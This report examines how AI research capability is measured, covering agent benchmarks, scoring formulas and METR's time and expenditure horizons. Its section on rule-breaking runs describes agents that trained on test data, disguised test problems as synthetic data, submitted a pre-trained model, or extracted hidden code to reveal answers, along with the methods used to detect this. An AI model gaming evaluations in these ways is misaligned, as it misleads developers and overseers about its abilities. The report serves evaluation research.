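# Measuring AI research capability, and whether reasoning-test scores track it

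## What AI research involves and what a benchmark records

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of developing and improving AI systems, from choosing questions to running experiments and reporting results. People still direct this work, but they now give parts of it to agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser and GPUs (the chips used to train AI models). Outsiders cannot easily see how much an agent could do without those people, but companies usually publish test scores with a new model. A reader who hears that a model has scored near the top of a very hard test may therefore ask whether it can do AI research.

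*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a test of 2,500 questions from dozens of academic subjects. All are closed-ended, meaning each has a definite answer that the test's makers hold in advance. Its makers made the modest claim that a high score would suggest expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions. Research ability is broader, since it means being able to carry AI research through all its stages, including choosing a question and judging what evidence settles it. Whether a score on closed-ended questions is evidence of research ability is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users take it to measure.

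Forecasters care about AI research capability because AI systems that have it might speed up the development of their own successors. In some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate would happen in months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. To estimate when this speedup might begin, forecasters commonly extend a trend line through past measurements. The research institute Epoch AI objects, in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), that these lines track whatever is easiest to measure, such as computing power or the length of coding tasks, rather than the ability to do AI research itself.

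Companies have also tied safety commitments to this ability. According to R&D World, OpenAI warned in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that a major acceleration of AI R&D could outpace safety measures. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the blogger Zvi discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A company that misjudges what its models can do in research will apply such commitments too early or too late.

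### One project from start to finish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four stages: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Epoch AI has a more detailed list of six categories and more than sixty tasks, modelled on a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to track automation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the records of the company's own coding agents into Epoch AI's six categories, which it lists as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch AI's scheme mostly agrees with that of Chan and colleagues, but it adds communication and treats building as a separate phase, whereas Chan and colleagues count writing code and collecting data as part of design.

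A hypothetical but ordinary project illustrates each phase. A team trains language models on text from the web, which contains many near-copies, such as licence agreements, agency news stories and mirrored manuals. Someone on the team suspects that training on these near-copies wastes computing power.

The team has to decide whether this idea is worth a month of work. It has four candidate projects of that size and enough GPUs for one. One member thinks an existing filter already removes most of the copies; another has read older work that makes the idea look promising. Nobody can look up the right choice, and the team may never find out if it chose badly, because it will not run the three projects it turned down.

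Next, the team has to design the experiment. It could train two models of the same size with the same computing power, one on the raw text and one on the text without near-copies. But removing copies leaves less text. If the second model sees the remaining text more often, the experiment compares two kinds of repetition; if the team adds new pages, any gain might come from those pages. The team plans to compare the models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on pages held out of training. If some of these pages have near-copies in the raw training text, the model trained on that text will already have seen those copies and will look better than it is.

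Next the team builds a program that finds near-copies among billions of pages, assembles the two datasets, and writes the code for the comparison. Then it runs the training, which in a small experiment can mean little more than starting the program. In a large experiment, a GPU may fail overnight or the loss may jump halfway through, and an engineer must choose between restarting from a saved copy and letting the run recover. Chan and colleagues describe monitoring large runs as a matter of rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. Epoch AI splits its "Run" category into monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping the service that answers users' requests reliable. A company needs that service, but running it is not part of the team's project.

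Suppose the model trained without copies ends with a loss 0.02 lower than the model trained with them. To check this result, the team trains each version again with a different random seed, the number that fixes the order of the data and the model's starting state. Two runs of the same version differ by 0.015, so a gap of 0.02 is weak evidence. The team also examines the discarded pages and finds that the filter removed many low-quality pages as well as copies. Removing those low-quality pages could by itself explain the gain, so the team returns to the design stage and adds a third model.

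Finally, it writes a memo reporting the result, how many filter settings it tried, and why it believes the result from the one that worked. Others then decide whether to use the filter in the company's main training run. OpenAI describes its research as a similar chain of steps, which includes designing an improvement, writing evaluations, building infrastructure, catching bugs, and integrating the winning ideas into a core training run. It adds that a failure at any step can hold up the whole chain.

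### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. *Humanity's Last Exam*, for example, is a collection of questions. Benchmarks for agents usually have tasks instead, each with instructions, files and a goal. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* describes an early agent benchmark that has the main parts of the format, with seven hand-made environments for machine-learning research.

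Besides its tasks, a benchmark has a scorer, which turns the agent's result into a number. The scorer may be an answer key, a program, another language model or a panel of experts. A task is verifiable if a program can score its result against a metric fixed in advance. "Here are a text collection and eight hours on one GPU; train the model with the lowest loss on these held-out pages" is verifiable, since a program can load the finished model and measure the loss. "Find out whether near-copies waste computing power" is not, although an agent might do much the same work to answer it. A few fields of research already have automatic checkers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of AutoML, where software searches for good model designs and settings using an objective that a program can measure, and formal theorem proving, where a proof assistant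 mechanically accepts or rejects a proof.

A model is tested inside a harness (often called a "scaffold"), the software that supplies its tools, memory handling, prompts and retry rules. One harness may let the model keep notes and rerun failed code, while another stops at the first error. Because of such differences, METR tested the same two models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in two different harnesses. Scores depend on both the model and the harness, and Chan and colleagues list this sensitivity to the set-up among the main limits of such tests. Ding and colleagues cite an audit which found that evaluations of agents often omit two details readers need, the harness and the cost.

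The budget is the time, tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write), money or compute that a system may use on a task. It also includes the number of attempts. METR reported the best score among *k* runs, for several values of *k*. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* at 20%, eight runs raise the chance of at least one success to 83%. The increase comes from having more attempts and a scorer to pick the best one, not from a better model. The project about near-copies has no such scorer for the finished study, so a team with eight competing reports would have to work out which one to believe.

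Some benchmarks also have a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. METR collected 71 attempts at seven tasks by 61 machine-learning experts, under conditions equivalent to the agents'. It reasoned that agents that do much worse than experts with equal resources probably cannot automate the experts' research. Matching the experts is weaker evidence that agents can automate that research, because they could still fail at work the seven tasks leave out. How to interpret a baseline also depends on its conditions. METR advises readers of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor, not for somebody who already knows the project.

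Benchmarks also become less useful as they saturate, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. For example, several good models might score 96 or 97 on a 100-question test whose answer key has three errors. The remaining differences would reflect luck and the faulty key, and a much better model would have almost no room to score higher. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's tests of cyber-attack skills.

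Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data, is harder to notice. For example, a task may ask an agent to fix a bug from a public software project. If the fix has been online for years, the model may have trained on it, and the agent may reproduce it without working anything out. Chan and colleagues warn of this risk in tests built from GitHub, the competition site Kaggle or published papers. *Humanity's Last Exam* keeps a private set of questions as a safeguard. A model that does far better on the public questions than on comparable private ones has probably trained on the public ones.

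### Which stages a program can score

A program can check some part of every phase. The table shows which parts these are for the project about near-copies, and which parts would still need a person's judgement.

| Phase | A program can check | Somebody must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | whether a prediction that one idea would beat another came true | whether the question deserved the month |
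| Design | whether the planned runs fit the budget | whether the comparison isolates the effect of the copies |
| Build | whether the filter passes its tests and runs fast enough | whether the tests cover the cases that matter |
| Run | whether training finished, and with what loss | whether to stop, restart or wait when a run looks odd |
| Analyse | whether the figures follow from the logs | whether something else explains the gain |
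| Communicate | whether the code reruns and the citations exist | whether the memo leaves out anything that would change a reader's mind |

Building and running have the most entries in the middle column, and test-makers have concentrated on work that is easy to check. Chan and colleagues find that current evaluations mostly cover software engineering and call for new ones on generating and selecting ideas. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes the result as a selection bias, because requiring that a machine be able to mark each answer right or wrong keeps messy tasks out of the benchmark. The researchers Epoch AI interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described six areas of work and distinguished planning research directions from planning experiments in detail, but they too all concentrated on software engineering when they predicted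 what AI would automate.

A program can check only part of the work of choosing a research question. Chan and colleagues mention an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. That task is verifiable, but somebody else had to supply the ideas. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) gives the agent more of the work. The agent gets no field or topic, only a procedure of about 2,400 words. It must write at least twelve questions, take no more than a third of them from any one technology or field, and submit its best five to a critic. The questions concern fields outside computer science, but the stage of research is the same. A program could enforce the counting rules. The study relies on critique and a reviewer to judge the merit of the questions and the work that follows, and the reviewer must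 write down the result they expect before re-running the checks.

Reporting is also misleading, because a paper can look finished when the research behind it is not. Ding and colleagues point out that a paper's claim may rest on a weak comparison, a run that nobody can repeat, an invented citation or one lucky result out of many. Of the 24 research systems they examined, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run.

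AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the general objection to relying on verifiable tasks, that in much AI research, researchers can't tell right away whether an attempt has succeeded and have to test hypotheses, backtrack and try unusual approaches before they know. How much this weakens the evidence from benchmarks depends on how much of AI R&D is like this. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes instead that much of the work reduces to software engineering. If so, coding benchmarks cover most of what matters.

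The assumption is plausible if we count hours, since most of the hours in the invented project would go into the filter, the datasets and the training runs. But the mistakes that could have ruined the project, such as held-out pages with copies in the training text or a filter that also removed rubbish, came up in the few hours of design and analysis, and flawless code would not have prevented them. Automating the coding would also speed up the project only so far. If coding took 60% of the team's time and an agent reduced that to nothing, the other 40% would remain, so the project would go at most two and a half times as fast. OpenAI expects that as automation advances in its own research, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of the researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. Some tasks might disappear. Epoch AI suggests, for example, that AI systems with other ways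 of communicating may not need to write each other memos. But they would probably still need to choose what to test and decide whether the result holds.

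## Scoring agents on machine-learning tasks with a known target

Most benchmarks of AI research ability consist of verifiable tasks. An early example is METR's RE-Bench (2024), which has seven environments. Many later benchmarks resemble it.

In each RE-Bench environment, the agent starts with a working solution to a research-engineering problem and tries to improve it. METR also prepared a strong solution of its own, the reference. Different environments have different metrics, so METR rescales each result into a normalised score, which is 0 for the starting solution and 1 for the reference:

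score = (result − start) / (reference − start)

METR's human experts had eight hours for each attempt. They scored above zero in 82% of their 71 attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24%, so an agent that scores below 1, the reference's score, may still be better than most of the experts. The comparison also depends on the time limit. The agents METR tested in 2024 outscored the experts when both had two hours but fell behind when both had much longer.

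### A ten-hour run

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions. The agent has ten hours and receives a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and one H100 GPU, but no starter code, data or settings. It may use any training method but may not train on the benchmark's test questions, change the scoring code or submit a different model.

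In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a test in which a model completes short Python functions. The agent first tried the untrained model on 20 problems, and it solved none. The agent then searched the web for coding datasets and wrote a training program with a filter that removed examples resembling HumanEval problems. Its first training job, with 203,178 examples, was far too big. The job hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete, and the agent had less than four hours left.

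The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. The scoring program crashed because a configuration file was missing, so the agent downloaded it. The model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems. With under an hour left, the agent did a last round of training on 30,000 examples, which raised this to 37.3%, and copied the resulting model into the submission folder. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes, and the agent's own use of Opus 4.5 cost $4.62.

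This work covers the build and run stages of a research project. The agent planned its time badly, noticed, and recovered. But it never had to decide whether improving the HumanEval score was worthwhile, or what a score of 37.3% would mean.

Rank and colleagues then score the submitted model on the target benchmark. For most benchmarks, a program compares answers with a key, while a language model grades the creative writing and the health advice. Each agent works on 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the unmodified base models and 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, averaged 9.9%.

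Much of the gain so far may come from teaching the models to format their answers. Base models often know an answer but write it in a form that the scorer rejects. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models scored 18.1% without any training. The researchers expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by fixing formats, but think going past 50% would probably take reinforcement learning, learning from stronger models, or new methods.

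Agents have already beaten the developers on a narrow target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of function calling, in which a model must write a correct command for a software tool. Google's version scores 67%, but Google trained it for general use, while the agent trained its version for this one test. Epoch AI interprets the average over all 28 combinations as broad competence at post-training. That fairly describes the agent, but each model it produces has to be good at only one thing.

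### Reproducing, competing and improving

Other benchmarks differ mainly in how much of the work is already done for the agent. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data of a published study and has to reproduce its results. CORE-Bench has 270 such tasks, drawn from 90 papers in social science, medicine and computer science (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026, *AIRS-Bench*).

In *PaperBench* (2025), the agent has to replicate a paper from scratch, including writing the code. The benchmark has 20 papers that the machine-learning conference ICML selected for special presentation in 2024. Each paper has a rubric that breaks the work into small requirements, because no single number could measure whether a replication succeeded. One requirement is code that generates a certain model's predictions on a certain dataset and grades them by exact match. One paper's rubric has 123 entries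 and another's has 2,551.

AiScientist, the system presented in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), averaged 33.7 out of 100 on PaperBench, while the best comparable system averaged 22.6. AiScientist scored 49.5 on one paper and 14.8 on another. A full evaluation costs about $832, which discourages people from repeating it. Because the rubric gives credit for code as well as results, a score of 33.7 doesn't mean that the system reproduced a third of the findings.

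MLE-bench tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, where people compete to make the best predictions on hidden data. Its usual measure is the share of competitions in which the agent's result would have earned a medal on the human leaderboard. Rank and colleagues cite a system from 2025 that reached medal level in up to 47% of them. Each competition already has human results to compare against, but an agent that narrowly missed a medal in all 75 would score zero. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by reporting the agent's average percentile on the leaderboard.

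A Kaggle competitor can do well by tuning and combining known models. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to measure whether agents can invent better methods. In each of its 140 tasks, the agent may rewrite only one component, such as the optimiser (the rule by which training adjusts a model), and its version must work in at least three different settings. The agent can read the code of at least three human methods, including the best that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce, whereas some other tests withhold a known method to see whether agents can rediscover it. The agent can take 20 actions and run three tests before it submits.

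The best agent, again Claude Opus 4.6, scored 28.1 on its first attempt and 36.0 on its final one, against 42.6 for the best human methods. Lyu and colleagues conclude that agents remain far from reliably beating human methods, though their results by field are more mixed. Opus 4.6 beat the human methods in optimisation and theory, for instance, by 50.1 to 41.3, but trailed them in the sciences, by 28.2 to 43.3. Experts who read the agents' submissions found that most recombined parts of methods the agents had seen and presented the combination as new. The agents rarely introduced new mechanisms and seldom explained why they should help.

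*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) also starts from existing research code, with 18 tasks in areas such as privacy, fairness and robustness. It compares six agents that all use GPT-5.4, so the differences between scores come from how each agent decides what to try next. An agent can test its code on validation data 100 times for feedback, and the benchmark's software then scores its best version once on hidden test data. The top agent, which explores many lines of work in a branching tree, averaged 0.193. A much simpler agent, which keeps a change only if it helps, averaged 0.192. Both numbers measure improvement over the starting code, and there is no human score to compare them with.

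AIRS-Bench gives the agent a problem, a dataset and a metric from a published paper, but no starting code. The agent has 24 hours on one H200 GPU to write and train a model. It then submits a file of predictions, which a program compares with answers the agent never sees. The reference is the best published result. In February 2026, Lupidi and colleagues reported that agents had beaten it on 4 of the 20 tasks, using models that were already old, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini.

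By August, an agent built on an open-weights model with 27 billion parameters averaged 0.684 on a scale where 1 is the published record, according to Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*. When the agent wrote 15 candidate solutions at a time and the same model predicted which was most worth running, the average rose to 0.711. It rose to 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing. An agent that could run all 15 candidates without the extra compute being counted, and keep the best on validation data, reached 0.748. Choosing with the help of pilots therefore achieved about 70% of the gain from running every candidate. Choosing which experiment to run is part of research judgement, and here a program could score that choice, although the agent was still given the problem and the metric.

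### How the choice of scale changes the result

A score of 0.7 on one of these benchmarks can't be set beside a score of 0.7 on another, because each has its own formula. AIRS-Bench starts by measuring how far a result *s* is from the best possible result, *s*<sub>opt</sub>, on a logarithmic scale:

φ(*s*) = −log<sub>10</sub>|*s* − *s*<sub>opt</sub>|

It then places the agent between the worst score that any agent got, *s*<sub>min</sub>, and the published record, *s*<sub>sota</sub>:

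score = (φ(*s*) − φ(*s*<sub>min</sub>)) / (φ(*s*<sub>sota</sub>) − φ(*s*<sub>min</sub>))

With the logarithm, the score depends on the factor by which the error shrinks, so cutting an error from 0.2 to 0.1 counts as much as cutting it from 0.02 to 0.01. This makes sense for mature problems, where each further hundredth of accuracy is usually harder to get.

Suppose an agent reaches an accuracy of 0.8 on a task where the optimum is 1.0, the worst result is 0.5 and the record is 0.9. Then φ is 0.301 for the worst result, 0.699 for the agent and 1 for the record. The agent's score is (0.699 − 0.301) / (1 − 0.301), or about 0.57. A linear scale from 0.5 to 0.9 would give it 0.75.

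MLS-Bench gives 0 to the worst human method and 0.5 to the best, which leaves the upper half of the scale for results that beat the best human method. When a metric has a known limit, the formula is

score = ((*x* − *x*<sub>floor</sub>) / (*x*<sub>bound</sub> − *x*<sub>floor</sub>))<sup>γ</sup>

where *x*<sub>floor</sub> is the worst human result, *x*<sub>bound</sub> is the limit, and γ is the power that makes the best human result come out at exactly 0.5. If the metric has no limit, an S-shaped curve through the same two points takes the formula's place. FML-bench divides the agent's improvement over the starting code by the whole theoretical range of the metric, and it counts a result below the starting code as 0:

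score = max(0, (agent − start) / |best possible − worst possible|)

The next table applies each formula to the invented case. In this case, the starting solution and the worst human method also score 0.5, and the reference and the best human method also score 0.9.

| Scale | What scores 0 | Score of the 0.9 result | Score of the agent's 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, as in RE-Bench | the starting solution | 1 | 0.75 |
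| AIRS-Bench | the worst agent | 1 | 0.57 |
| MLS-Bench | the worst human method | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| FML-bench | the starting code | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The choice of scale can also change which of two agents looks better. Suppose there are two tasks with the same optimum, worst result and record as before. Agent A gets 0.8 on both, while agent B gets 0.97 on one and 0.6 on the other. On the linear scale, A has the higher average, 0.75 to 0.71. On the AIRS-Bench scale, B leads by 0.94 to 0.57 because getting within 0.03 of the optimum earns so much credit. If these were two settings of a single MLS-Bench task, A would win by 0.20 to 0.07. MLS-Bench combines settings with a geometric mean (the square root of the product, when there are two), so one bad setting greatly lowers the score for the whole task. The better choice is B for someone who wants new records and A for someone who wants a dependable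 method.

A logarithmic scale also gives a perfect result an infinite score, because the result has no error. *AIRA_2* (2026) lists an infinite score for an AIRS-Bench task in which an agent reached an accuracy of 1.0, and notes that perfect results usually come from unfair solutions. The bottom of the scale can also move. If a new, worse agent got 0.3 on the invented task and the benchmark's makers updated the minimum, the score of the agent that got 0.8 would rise from 0.57 to 0.64, even though its result hadn't changed.

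Weights matter in the same way. PostTrainBench weights each of its seven benchmarks by

*w* = 1 / (developers' score − base model's score)

and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Official post-training lifts function calling from 1.5% to 85.0%, so that test gets only about 7% of the weight. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it lifts the score from 1.7% to 29.2%, so AIME gets about 23%. With these weights, Claude Opus 4.5 averages 17.1%, which is below the 18.1% of the untrained models with worked examples in the prompt. With equal weights, Opus 4.5 would average 21.9% and the untrained models 18.9%. So even the question of whether this agent's training beat a good prompt has a different answer under each weighting.

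### Runs that break the rules

An agent trying to raise its score may engage in what researchers call reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure.

Benchmark makers keep the scoring out of agents' reach to try to prevent cheating. In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 134 long tasks, the agent works in an isolated environment and sends its results to a separate one, where hidden tests score them. Lyu and colleagues lock the training settings and evaluation code, turn off web search, and reject submitted models that have too many parameters. When they removed this size limit as an experiment, some agents beat the best human method just by submitting a bigger model.

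Prevention is harder when the agent has internet access and full control of the training data, as in PostTrainBench. There, a language model reads the code, training scripts and data from each run and flags suspected violations. Rank and colleagues report 23 flags for training on test material, across five agents. The highest-scoring agent, Claude Opus 4.6, received 12 of them in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, in second place, received none. Some agents loaded the test set openly, and others copied test problems into data they labelled synthetic. After its own training failed several times, one agent submitted a model that the model's developer had already post-trained. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may miss violations or flag runs that have none.

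Another way to find problems is to compare the score the agent can see with a score on data it can't. Srikanth and colleagues gave agents a public score to work with and graded them on a private one. On tasks about writing fast GPU programs, they measured a reward-hacking rate of 55% for the agent they started with and 32% for the version produced by eight days of automatic rewriting. The rate was 39% for an agent their engineers had refined over two years.

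However, a gap between visible and hidden scores doesn't prove cheating. When Lyu and colleagues let automated search run for longer on some tasks, scores held or rose in the settings visible to the search and fell in the hidden one. The search had fitted its method too closely to the available examples, as human researchers also do, without breaking any rules. The hidden score is the right one to report in either case, but distinguishing cheating from overfitting requires reading the work.

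When a judge flags a run, Rank and colleagues give it the untrained model's score, as if the agent had done nothing. AIRS-Bench gives 0 to any failed or invalid submission. These penalties are sensible, but they combine ability and rule-following in one number. If each of Opus 4.6's 12 flags fell on a different run, a seventh of its runs entered the average with the untrained model's score, and the agent might have scored higher by following the rules. A company deciding whether to hand work to the agent would want that penalty in the average, while someone estimating what the agent is capable of would want to see the clean runs separately.

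### What a fixed metric leaves out

A program can score all these tasks because people have already defined what counts as success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that much research isn't like this, because an agent can't decide what evidence would settle a question just by raising a score in small steps.

In the project on near-copies in web text, the training text contained copies of the held-out pages, a flaw that the team had to find. An agent told only to minimize loss on those pages would have a reason to keep the copies, because they would improve its score.

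But a lot of AI research does consist of improving metrics fixed in advance. Lupidi and colleagues point out that benchmarks have driven much of the field's rapid progress, and they think research agents should improve the same way. A developer that wants a faster GPU program, or the same loss from less computing power, can state the goal beforehand and check whether an agent has reached it. Kirgis and colleagues themselves list cases where agents reportedly beat people at such work, including finding faster ways to train a small language model. If an agent makes training cheaper, the developer saves money even if the agent could never have chosen the problem.

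This is a good reason to take high scores seriously. How well they predict an agent's usefulness in a developer's work depends largely on how much compute a trial takes. In FML-bench a trial takes at most 40 minutes on one GPU, so an agent can run a hundred of them. A developer can't train its largest model a hundred times to compare a hundred ideas, so it has to test ideas on small models and judge which results will hold for large ones.

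Lyu and colleagues tried a small version of that problem. In five tasks about training language models, they let agents divide a fixed amount of computing power among up to 20 test runs, on models of four different sizes, before submitting a method for the largest. Of five models, only GPT-5.4 did better with this freedom than in the standard test, which allowed only a few full-size trials. Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot of computing power and did worse. Five tasks are few, and Foster and colleagues had more encouraging results, since their agent did use pilot experiments to make better choices. But those pilots ran on the same kind of GPU and the same dataset as the full solution. Predicting from a small model what will work in a larger one is harder, and developers have to do it before every large training run.

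## Comparing agents with people by time and by money

A developer can't tell from a score of 0.7 on AIRS-Bench how much human work an agent could take over. METR has proposed two measures in more familiar units: the time horizon, in hours of human work, and the expenditure horizon, in dollars.

### Fitting a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing custom GPU code to make a trading program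 run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

Kwa and colleagues measured how long most of the tasks take by timing professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and each run counted as a success or a failure. In the seven RE-Bench environments, which have continuous scores, a run succeeded if it reached the average score of people who had worked for about eight hours.

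Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 on very short tasks to near 0 on very long ones:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*. The fit gives two numbers for each model, *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the difference of the logarithms is zero and *p* is 0.5, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The value of β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

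METR's 2025 result for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite was a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. For *p* to be 0.8, β(log *h* − log *t*) must equal log 4, which is 1.386 in natural logarithms. Since log(289/27) is 2.371, β is 1.386/2.371, or 0.585. For an eight-hour task, β log(289/480) is 0.585 × (−0.507), or −0.297, so the predicted chance of success is σ(−0.297), or about 0.43.

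With β this low, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by only a third, so a model with a 50% horizon of under five hours would complete about 43% of eight-hour tasks but fail about a fifth of the tasks that take people half an hour. The horizon therefore depends heavily on the required success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were usually 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, and for Opus 4.5 the ratio is almost 11. A 50% success rate might be enough for somebody who checks every result, but leaving an agent unsupervised would require far more than 80%.

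An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Newer models have much longer horizons. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its suite couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

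*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The same report gives the doubling time of the horizon as roughly 3.6 months, compared with the roughly seven months that Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to early 2025.

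### Few long tasks, and three answers for one model

METR has had trouble keeping its tasks long enough to measure strong models. The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, as METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report. The larger suite it introduced in January has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. A few tasks, most with estimated lengths, can therefore determine where a strong model's curve crosses 50%. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, the upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate, or more than 20 hours. On the larger suite, it was 2.3 times the estimate.

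An unusually easy or hard set of tasks moves every model's horizon in the same direction, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's figure. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates in March 2026. The human times have a weakness too, because only successful attempts count towards a task's length. In the original paper, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. A task that half the people fail gets the same length as one that everybody finishes, provided that those who succeed take equally long.

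Cheating has caused a bigger problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's horizon depends on how one treats such runs.

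| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The 11,400 hours in the second row are more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several long tasks, so very little was left to estimate the curve for long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. Like the penalties in PostTrainBench, METR's usual rule combines ability and rule-following, so 11.3 hours may understate what the model could do without cheating. METR doesn't believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI R&D, but it based that judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

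### How close the tasks are to AI research

The seven RE-Bench environments are the tasks in the original suite most like AI research, and even they have fixed metrics. Most of the other tasks are ordinary software work. All of them are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

Kwa and colleagues checked how much this tidiness matters by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources are limited or the environment changes during the task. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. This is some evidence that the trend extends to less tidy work, though with shorter horizons. The comparison can't show whether it extends to research, because a program could score even the messiest of these tasks.

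The people METR timed were also new to the projects they worked on. In a small experiment with METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix issues. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon might save a maintainer 30 to 90 minutes.

Familiarity with the code explains part of the gap that Naam finds between benchmarks and real work. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those on real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If familiarity matters as much at those companies as it did at METR, it accounts for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a factor of roughly 2 to 8 for other differences, such as vaguer goals in real work.

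METR's November update includes tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing evaluations is a regular part of AI R&D, so a model can have a time horizon of about a week on checkable tasks and still be of no use for some other parts of AI R&D.

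### The NanoGPT speedrun

A time horizon also doesn't specify how much the agent may spend. This matters little if the agent stops improving long before it has cost as much as a person, but some agents now keep improving well past that point. The method also scores each run only as a pass or a fail, so it doesn't measure how good the result was.

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that deals with both problems, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which a human and an agent make equal progress on an optimisation problem. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Contestants use eight H100 GPUs to train the model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text, and may change almost anything about the training recipe. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2.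 The model is tiny by commercial standards, but methods from the contest have spread, including Muon, an optimiser first devised for NanoGPT that is now widely used.

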